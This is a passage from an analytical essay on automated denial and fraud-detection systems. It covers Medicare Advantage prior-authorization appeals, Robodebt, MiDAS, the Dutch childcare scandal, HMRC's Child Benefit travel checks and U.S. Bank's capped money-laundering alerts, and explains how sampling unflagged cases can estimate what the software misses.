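*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions on nursing facility admissions in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed ones. naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14 percent of them, and insurers reversed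 97 percent of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

Out of 1,000 denials, patients appealed 180 and won 171. The total number of wrong denials also depends on the 820 that patients didn't appeal, and the appeals provide no direct evidence about those.

| Assumption about the 820 denials nobody appealed | Wrong denials out of 1,000 |
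|---|---|
| None was wrong | 171 |
| They were wrong half as often as the appealed ones | 561 |
| They were wrong as often as the appealed ones | 950 |

If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of the denials were wrong. Critics who say nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate" make the same assumption as the table's last row, with much weaker evidence. The Minnesota complaint alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that they won about 90 percent of those appeals.

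Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make unappealed denials more accurate than appealed ones. But people also don't appeal because they are ill, don't know their rights or can pay the bill themselves. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the reviewer misjudged the file. EviCore says it most often denies requests because the doctor left out necessary information, which an appeal can supply.

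Reading a random sample of denials avoids these problems. The inspector general did this in 2022 for prior authorization denials of all kinds and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2023, according to Potter's summary, patients appealed about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so roughly 10 percent of all denials were reversed. The sample's 13 percent is much closer to that minimum than to 80 percent. The two figures come from different years, and nursing facility denials may be worse than average, but the comparison is a strong reason not to apply the success rate of appeals to every denial.

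High reversal rates are not inevitable. Insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association. UnitedHealth's 99.7 percent rate means its appeal staff almost never agreed with its first reviewers. Either the first reviews were very poor, or the company conceded nearly any nursing facility case that a patient contested.

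Conceding appeals costs an insurer little when few people file them. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If all of those appeals had succeeded for the nerve test, Cigna would have paid back about $120,000 of its $2.4 million in annual savings. Appeals therefore give an insurer little financial reason to improve its first decisions.

An insurer could also reduce reversals without helping patients who don't appeal. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. Their stated goal was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate report suggests they may have meant to correct only the denials that patients would contest. That would have lowered the reversal rate while leaving the other denials in place.

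### New laws and a Medicare trial

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must decide, and any AI tool must consider the patient's own history and not rely only on group data. The law strengthened a section of the state's health code that plaintiffs in the Cigna case were already using. Texas has since barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

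These laws would make PxDx's batch denials hard to defend, but they govern only the denial. EviCore's dial controls an earlier step, how many requests reach a reviewer, so a company could comply with all three laws and still raise that number. State laws also have limited reach, as the dismissal of claims in Minnesota showed. For Medicare Advantage, the federal Medicare agency told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. That rule addresses the central complaint about nH Predict, though proving a violation would require evidence of what the reviewer relied on.

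Medicare is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in its traditional program, which has rarely required permission in advance. By contrast, private Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026 and covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Technology companies screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any decision against payment.

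Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them the same interest in denials that EviCore has under its riskier contracts, so the results will be hard to interpret if Medicare reports only savings. Spending could fall because there is less waste or because patients go without useful care. During EviCore's work for Vermont's Medicaid program, for example, requests for heart scans fell by 38 percent in little more than a year. The company would attribute the drop to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests, while doctors blame the effort of fighting for approval. Denial rates and appeals can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include requests that doctors never made.

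### What the signature needs

A doctor needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the software's. At four minutes each, the slowest pace one EviCore doctor said she was allowed, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy about 77 doctors for two months at 130 hours a month. Cigna would probably have paid many of the claims instead. A minimum review time would discourage denials of small claims without banning them, but insurers would pay for some unnecessary tests.

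More time does little good if reviewers can't see the patient's record. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex. Van Terheyden won only when a reviewer read his file. A reviewer who sees just the mismatch that triggered the alert can only confirm the software's finding that the codes don't match.

The reviewer must also be free to approve care. Insurers have assured senators that people make all final denials, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. In their 2026 letter to Humana, the senators ask a more useful question: what does the company do to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing its clinicians? A CVS manager linked success in sending doctors fewer unnecessary cases to a higher denial rate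 among the cases they did receive. A doctor who knows of such a goal has a reason unrelated to the patient to deny care.

Targets for agreement with the software are the most harmful, because they penalize doctors for disagreeing, which the law requires them to be able to do. An insurer that wants to measure its reviewers could instead have a second doctor reread a random sample of their approvals and denials without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision. The sample would include denials that patients never appealed, and reviewers would gain nothing by agreeing with a wrong prediction.

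## Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Insurers that automate denials usually still need a doctor's signature, but some welfare agencies have used software to accuse people of taking too much money, with an official reviewing a case only if the person objected. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both worked this way. In the Netherlands and Britain, officials acted on each flagged family but lacked the information they needed to notice the software's mistakes.

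### An average in place of an officer

Australians on income support must declare their earnings each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. For years, the Department of Human Services compared these declarations with the annual income that employers reported to the tax office. In this ordinary exception queue, software found the discrepancies, and compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the largest and most suspicious each year. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply exact pay records. This description comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt, as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

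Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. It made the same comparison without the officer. The department sent each recipient a notice with the employer's figure and asked for an explanation through a website. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't document a different figure, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole financial year. It then calculated a debt as if the person had earned that average every fortnight.

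Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June, the second half of Australia's financial year. She truthfully reports no income in those 13 fortnights. Robodebt's software divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as her income in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rate), she appears to have been overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. The department added a 10 percent penalty, which brings her bill to about A$6,080. She owes nothing, because the law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight.

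An officer who compared the dates of her job with the dates of her benefits would have found the mistake in minutes. The software could not catch it because it consisted of "extremely rigid" business rules that would stay the same until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The government planned to apply these rules to 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them all, whereas Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week. It was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Commission thought the officers' earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money, so the department was pursuing weaker cases with less checking.

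The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The department still employed compliance officers, but it deliberately left their phone number off the letters and told the officers to send callers back to the website. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people had to challenge mistakes without knowing how their debts had been calculated.

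In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, and some later notices went to addresses that people had left years before. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts against 99,404 people based on averaged income, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

The errors became public almost at once. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) accepted that the software raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

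Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those recipients' cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. The government did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, when a Federal Court case ended with a declaration that they could not establish a debt.

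The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. In June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Some welfare recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

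### Fraud findings without a reviewer

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on new claims. Until August 2015, the software could decide that a person had committed fraud without any staff member looking at the claim. State law set the penalty at four times the amount supposedly taken.

The software often lacked the facts it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that describe a major fault in importing data into MiDAS. A reviewer might have noticed that a file was incomplete and asked the claimant or employer for the rest. The accused could not easily supply the missing facts themselves. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least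 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, which kept them from appealing in time.

Lawyers for claimants sued in 2015, and federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, pressed the state to re-examine the fraud cases. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. In the first review, the state and the U.S. Department of Labor checked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent.

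The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer alone had decided the cases in this first review, and that the state was then reviewing 28,000 others. This implies that staff had some part in deciding those others. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed by May 2017.

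The gap between 93 and 47.5 percent suggests that staff prevented many false accusations, but it doesn't establish how many, because the agency did not divide the cases at random and staff may have received the ones with stronger evidence. The 47.5 percent figure also came from an unfinished review. Even so, if almost half of the findings that involved staff were wrong, those staff probably worked from the same faulty data or had little chance to disagree with it.

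In 2016 the auditor had found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings stood, almost exactly the share that survived the state's review of the computer's decisions. Michigan's software was wrong so often that the error rate hardly depended on who appealed, whereas appeals against US health insurers are a much poorer guide to the denials that were not appealed.

In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). According to a University of Michigan (2024) explainer, about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and the lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement after almost nine years. That count may be incomplete, because a state lawyer told a court that the agency had also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims from the previous six years, according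 to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

### A risk score without reasons

The Dutch tax authorities used software only to choose whom to investigate. A self-learning model scored parents' applications for childcare allowance by the risk that they were inaccurate. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand, but the model gave no reasons for its scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that the model led to racial profiling. The model's inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

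The official could see the family's application but not why it had been flagged. An official told that an invoice was missing could have asked for it and closed the case. A reviewer who knows only that the score is high has no specific doubt to resolve and may keep looking until they find a problem. The official also could not see that citizenship had raised the score, so the manual check did not protect against that kind of bias.

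How much a family lost depended on a separate rule. A family that could not justify a small part of its allowance had to repay all of it. Suppose 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 families without Dutch citizenship each receive €10,000, and 100 families in each group have made an honest €300 mistake. The model sends 5 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second to be checked, and the checks find every mistake among the families checked.

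| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Families caught with a mistake | 5 | 15 |
| Total repaid if families return only the €300 | €1,500 | €4,500 |
| Total repaid under the all-or-nothing rule | €50,000 | €150,000 |

The model triples the burden on the second group under either rule, and the all-or-nothing rule multiplies the burden on both groups by 33. A fair model would still have led to financial ruin, but spread more evenly between the groups. If the rule had been milder, the model would still have discriminated, but families would have lost a few hundred euros each.

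Amnesty International makes a similar distinction. Its *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Q&A about the report, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The report appeared after the scandal had brought down the Dutch government. By then, tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, had been falsely accused of fraud, according to Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

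Fraud profiling continued after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### The check that needed experienced staff

Britain's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK to receive it. In 2024 it tested a way to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

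HMRC knew the data had gaps. Airlines send the records before departure, so they include people who never boarded. Experienced staff therefore first checked HMRC's payroll tax records, known as PAYE, for signs of a continuing job in the UK. HMRC then stopped the remaining families' payments and asked them to prove they lived there.

The UK National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC used temporary staff when it expanded the scheme in August 2025 because the experienced staff were not yet available. The payroll check required judgment, so HMRC moved it from the start of the process to the end, after a family had already lost its payments. Staff running the scheme made this decision at a workshop, and no senior official was clearly responsible for approving it. For travel to most European countries, the same staff also replaced the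 letter people received with a 14-page one containing more than 70 questions.

HMRC also searched five years of travel records instead of one, and noticed this only after the expansion had begun. By the end of October, it had stopped payments to 23,794 families.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Expansion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
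| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, the payroll check cleared people before they lost any money. In the expansion, it came too late for 5,327 families, but they were only 38 percent of the 14,156 eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped, so the delay explains less than half of the harm. Even in the pilot, HMRC had stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families, almost two in five of those it acted against. HMRC regarded that as a good result because half of its other Child Benefit enquiries had found no fraud or error. Before the expansion, HMRC's assessment described the effect on eligible families as a small administrative burden.

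The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family lost its benefit over a trip it never took because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland who flew out from Belfast and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that a senior HMRC official told members of Parliament the pilot had probably covered only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few to reveal the problem. The expansion covered about 800.

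HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff stopped the payments and judged the evidence themselves. This is level 5 on the scale of automation, as when an insurer's doctor must approve a denial. But staff who have only a travel record, and lack the skill to check it against payroll records, can do little except act on it. The order of events matters as well as the legal tests of human involvement, because HMRC's staff judged the evidence only after the family had lost the money.

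HMRC's performance figures did not reveal the problem. They covered ineligible claims and the money saved, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. The warning came from phone calls, journalists and members of Parliament. Weekly calls about the scheme rose from 132 in mid-September to more than 3,200 at the end of October. HMRC then stopped opening cases, ran the payroll check on everyone and let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents.

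### The complaints office as the exception queue

Robodebt and MiDAS acted first, and a person investigated only if the accused complained. HMRC's staff also stopped the money first and asked for an explanation afterward. The accused person's objection therefore served as the alert, and the complaints office and the tribunal became the actual exception queue.

Objections are poor alerts because many people who should object don't. They may have moved, misread the letter or thrown away their payslips. These agencies treated silence as evidence against the person, which makes a bad system look accurate. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 were overpaid. If the other 700 all reply and prove they weren't, the agency learns that 30 percent of its flags were correct. If 60 percent of those 700 never reply, as in the Robodebt pilots, the agency counts another 420 people as overpaid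 and records a success rate of 72 percent.

HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so its count of ineligible families probably includes some who never saw the letter or gave up on the form. The Detail reports that families successfully appealed about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. The strong result behind HMRC's expansion therefore depended partly on how many people managed to reply.

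Objections also come one at a time, while the fault in these systems lay in a rule that affected everyone. The Australian department could settle each tribunal case by finding better evidence about one recipient and leave averaging in place for the rest. Here too, in Dekker and Woods's terms, each wrong debt was an anomaly that an official could fix, while the rule that kept producing these debts was the exception. A complaints office can find and correct a bad rule only if someone there counts similar complaints and has the authority to stop the process that causes them.

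Waiting to check cases until people complain may not save much work. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the 23,794 cases. If a call and a payroll check each take ten minutes, the calls took about 3,750 hours, and checking everyone first would have taken about 3,970. HMRC had to do the payroll checks anyway. The Australian department designed its letters to discourage phone calls, but eventually had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

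Asking the flagged person for information can still be sensible. HMRC rightly argued that questioning fewer than 1 percent of claimants was better than making all of them periodically reconfirm their eligibility, and a family knows better than any database whether it has emigrated. This reasoning did not justify Robodebt, because the department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, while many recipients no longer had theirs. The burden of proof should fall on whoever can get the evidence more easily, and people shouldn't lose their income while they look for it.

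HMRC's new procedure, in use since March 2026, comes closer to this. Staff check payroll records first, and payments no longer stop when the first letter is sent. Families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments and another month before it makes a final decision. Families need two kinds of evidence instead of four. At first, HMRC opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked every one. However, a family that never receives the letters will still lose its benefit, though later than before.

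The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain the process in plain language. This would have helped recipients who could not understand their debts. It would have done less for those who never replied, so the report's proposal for a body that audits automated decisions may matter more. An auditor could have examined a sample of averaged debts without waiting for anyone to object.

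### Politics or software

These scandals can be blamed on governments rather than their software. Australian ministers wanted large savings from welfare and presented themselves as policing it. Officials knew from legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. Only two of the Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions, while 13 concern government lawyers and their advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the tribunal's rulings, argues that later reforms do little about the more powerful structural causes.

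Michigan introduced its software two years after restricting eligibility for unemployment benefits. Steve Gray, who advocated for claimants before running the unemployment agency, told Bridge Michigan that the state's low rate of benefit payments "was baked into the system". The legislature also set the 400 percent penalty, just as people rather than the risk model created the all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands.

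The best evidence for this view comes from 2015, before the website existed, when the department's staff handled Robodebt interventions manually. They still relied on the employer's figure if a recipient did not answer. Staff who must apply an unlawful rule produce unlawful debts, so putting them back into the process would not have been enough unless they also had the authority to reject the average, as the earlier officers did.

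But politics alone does not explain the scale. Ministers could not have sent out a year's worth of cases every week if an officer had needed to spend an hour or two on each one. Because review by officers was slow and expensive, it had limited the damage a bad rule could do. Michigan's legislature did not cause the faulty data import either, and even a state with a harsh policy had reason to fix it, since wrong accusations led to refunds and lawsuits.

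Britain's case is a useful test because its politics were much milder. HMRC had a lawful aim and a pilot with promising results, and the change that did much of the harm came from its own staff, who wanted to keep the work going with the people they had. HMRC still stopped payments to more than 14,000 eligible families in three months. Software that flags thousands of people can cause this kind of harm without pressure from ministers if payments are stopped before the flags are checked.

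Politics had more influence on how long the harm lasted. HMRC began to change its process within two to four weeks of seeing the problem and had completed 93 percent of the eligible families' cases by the end of December. The Australian government had similar warnings from the press in early 2017, but it attacked the people who complained and kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

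## Checking the cases that nobody flagged

HMRC learned of its mistakes within weeks because families phoned to complain. When a bank's software misses a money launderer, usually nobody complains and no alert enters the queue, so the bank has to read unflagged cases to estimate its misses. U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, did this for about five years and then stopped because the results were so bad.

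### U.S. Bank's alert caps

From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank monitored its customers with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored each month's transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts a month, regardless of risk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. A second tool, Queries, applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that usually raised the most.

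The caps allowed the bank to employ fewer people. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. Security Blanket alone reduced staffing needs only slightly, however. Reviewing the 1,000 monthly alerts that the bank gave up would have occupied fewer than three people at twenty minutes per alert, and only eight at an hour per alert.

From 2007, investigators also read samples of the cases that fell just below the caps on Queries. In November 2011, staff concluded that 30 to 80 percent of the cases they had tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the average at 50 percent. The large US banks surveyed in 2018 filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts, so the cases U.S. Bank was ignoring were probably around ten times as likely to lead to a SAR as the alerts those banks reviewed.

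Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in a 2009 memo that a "regulator could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to review more alerts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had repeatedly told the bank not to base its monitoring on staffing levels, and the bank avoided telling the OCC about the caps. In 2013, employees listed the caps among the program's weaknesses in a presentation for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references.

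Questions from the OCC led the bank to investigate its own practices in June 2014. A consultant then sampled accounts that had fallen below the limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 accounts from Queries (38 percent) and 21 of 97 from Security Blanket (22 percent). Because the samples were small, the true share for Queries could have been anywhere from about 27 to 50 percent, but even 27 percent would have been reason enough to hire more investigators.

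The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept Security Blanket's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500. The higher limit would have produced at most 16,500 more alerts over those 33 months, so at least 3.4 percent of them would have led to a SAR. This is close to the usual rate at large banks, which suggests that the alerts above the lower limit were about as useful as ordinary ones.

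The bank also had a 90-day rule, under which Queries raised no new alert on an account that had produced one in the past 90 days. If an account raised an alert on January 2 and the bank filed a SAR on it, the customer could then move any amount of money until April without triggering another Queries alert. From a review of three Queries rules, the consultant estimated that the 90-day rule had suppressed as many as 6,000 alerts worth pursuing in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. FinCEN gives the figure as about 6,888. Tests just below a threshold do not cover suppressed cases, so a bank has to sample those separately.

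After the OCC ordered the bank to fix its program in 2015, the bank re-examined past transactions, generally only six months of them for each fault. This look-back generated 24,179 new alerts and led to 2,121 late SARs on about $719 million of transactions. The caps and other limits on alerts accounted for 1,528 of these SARs, and most of the others concerned high-risk customers or money transfers that the software had not monitored. About 9 percent of the new alerts led to a report, roughly twice the usual rate. At twenty minutes per alert, ten more investigators could have read all the new alerts in six months, though writing the reports would have taken longer.

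In February 2018, FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty and the OCC another $75 million. The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million and admitted that the bank had willfully failed to maintain an adequate program. FinCEN counted the forfeiture toward its own penalty. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and staff had written in a memo that the investigators were "stretched dangerously thin".

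### How below-the-line testing works

The practice that U.S. Bank abandoned is known in banking as below-the-line testing. Suppose a bank flags any customer who deposits at least $20,000 in cash within a week, and wants to know whether that limit is too high.

The bank first chooses a band below the threshold, such as $15,000 to $20,000. If 4,000 customers a month fall in that band, it might draw 300 of them at random. Vis (2022), in *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, chose simple random sampling because it requires no assumptions about a population that nobody has examined. An analyst who instead picked the most suspicious-looking customers might learn more about how criminals avoid the rule, but could not use the results to estimate how many criminals the bank misses.

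The bank should mix the 300 cases with ordinary alerts so that reviewers don't know which ones come from below the line. People who expect a case to be harmless demand more evidence before they report it. The bank should also give the 300 cases as much time and attention as the alerts. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* warns that banks often review sampled cases more quickly, for example without contacting the customer. If a quick review wrongly closes a case, the case counts as harmless and the bank underestimates its misses.

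Next, the bank compares the results on either side of the threshold. Suppose 30 of 300 alerts above it lead to a report (10 percent), and so do 24 of the 300 sampled cases below it (8 percent). The threshold then barely separates suspicious customers from harmless ones. If the bank lowers it to $15,000, it will get 4,000 more alerts a month, enough work for ten analysts, and file about 320 more reports. Analysts will spend about four hours reading alerts for each additional report.

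The bank then tests the band from $10,000 to $15,000 and finds two suspicious customers in 300. At that rate, each report takes 50 hours of work, and the bank might reasonably stop there. But with only two cases to go on, the true share could be as high as 2.4 percent, or 14 hours per report, so a bank that is close to a decision should enlarge its sample first.

Testing many possible thresholds in this way requires many reviews. In simulations with 20 candidate thresholds and samples of 264 transactions, Vis found that the approach needing the fewest reviews was to test the middle threshold first, discard the half that the result ruled out, and repeat. This takes at most about five tests, or 1,320 reviews, whereas testing every threshold in turn could take 5,280. Vis used synthetic data and recommended further experiments with real transactions.

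Finally, the bank records its decision and the reasons for it. The FFIEC expects managers to document their thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks and test them periodically. It also advises that the compliance officer or senior management generally approve changes. That approval would not have helped at U.S. Bank, where the people in charge of compliance were protecting the caps.

U.S. Bank never had its SearchSpace software independently validated, despite the OCC's recommendations. The employee who managed the software wrote the validation reports, and a colleague read and signed them. The employee told the colleague that regulators might one day force the bank to pay outside auditors "tens of thousands" of dollars for a proper review, but that the colleague's signature was enough "until we are forced to go there." Managers whose budget would have to cover extra staff should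 not control the test of unflagged cases or be able to cancel it.

US regulators have since relaxed part of their guidance. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The new guidance does not cover simple fixed rules, like the $20,000 limit above, and the OCC will not criticize banks for departing from the guidance. The FFIEC's advice to test thresholds does cover fixed rules, but a bank that finds many misses still creates evidence that it knew about them, as U.S. Bank did. Regulators who want banks to test should therefore be much more lenient with a bank that finds and fixes a problem than with one that stops looking.

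### What a clean sample proves

Below-the-line testing covers only one band. To estimate all its misses, a bank could draw a random sample from everything the software did not flag. Suppose it reads 300 cases and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the unflagged cases were bad, the chance of 300 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 1 percent, so the bank can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of its unflagged cases are bad. When a sample contains no bad cases, dividing three by its size gives approximately this limit. The stricter two-sided formula that Vis uses gives 1.2 percent.

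At the bank with 10 million transactions a month, the software leaves about 9.9 million unflagged. One percent of those is 99,000, so the clean sample is compatible with anywhere from zero to 99,000 misses. The true number is 200. Because the bank catches 800 suspicious transactions, it learns only that its sensitivity is between 0.8 and 100 percent.

The bank would have to read far more cases to find even one miss. If it reads a random share *f* of the unflagged transactions and *M* of them are bad, the chance that it finds none is

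(1 − f)^M

With 200 misses, the chance that a random sample contains none of them falls to 5 percent when the sampled fraction *f* is about 1.5 percent, or 147,000 transactions. Reading them would take 49,000 hours, more than the bank's 259 analysts work in a month.

The bank can find misses with much less review work where they are concentrated. The table divides the 200 misses among three score bands, using invented numbers.

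| Band | Transactions | Misses | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Next band down | 450,000 | 50 | 26,000 | 8,700 |
| Everything else | 9.4 million | 50 | 547,000 | 182,000 |

Four analysts could test the top band in a month. They would find about one suspicious transaction in every 500 they read. Each would take 167 hours to find, compared with 42 hours for those above the threshold. The bank could then decide whether to lower the threshold.

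Checking alerts that software closes automatically also takes little work. A model as good as the one Eddin and colleagues built would close about 80,000 of the bank's alerts, including 80 true ones. A random sample of 2,900 closed alerts would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of the 80. This tests the software, while Coinbase's auditors tested the reviewers by rereading alerts that people had closed.

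### Bad cases that look ordinary

Sampling by score band relies on the score being accurate. The software scored the 50 misses in the bottom band as ordinary transactions, and no affordable sample is likely to find them. They may also be the most important misses, since a careful criminal tries to look like everyone else. If the bank tests only the top band and finds few misses, it still knows nothing about those in the bottom band.

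Some transactions don't have a score. U.S. Bank let people who were not its customers send money through Western Union at its branches, but its monitoring software, SearchSpace, did not cover their transfers. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. No sample of the software's records, however large, would have included these transfers. A bank needs to draw its sample from its payment records instead.

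Other sources can reveal problems that a sample is too small to find. U.S. Bank's staff had filled in referral forms about suspicious Western Union transfers for years, but the bank did not investigate these referrals until June 2013. The consultant concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 SARs because it ignored the forms written between June 2009 and December 2011.

The Dutch Banking Association recommends sorting known misses by type of crime, because software can perform well overall and still miss nearly all of one type. People have to do this, since the software's explanation of a low score gives little information about the behavior it overlooked. Banks can also try software that looks for unusual behavior in ways the existing rules don't. This produces more false alerts, but it can find customers whom the current system scores as safe.

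### Programs that sample everything

Random samples of a whole population work better when the problem is common. The table shows how many randomly chosen cases an organization would have to read to estimate the share of bad ones to within a fifth of its true value, with 95 percent confidence. The legal figure comes from a hypothetical lawsuit, and the Medicare row uses the share of money paid improperly as if it were the share of claims paid improperly.

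| What the organization samples | Share that is bad | Cases to read |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare claims | 6.55% | 1,400 |
| Documents set aside in a lawsuit | 1% | 9,400 |
| Views of violent posts on Facebook | 0.2% | 48,000 |
| The bank's unflagged transactions | 0.002% | 3.2 million |

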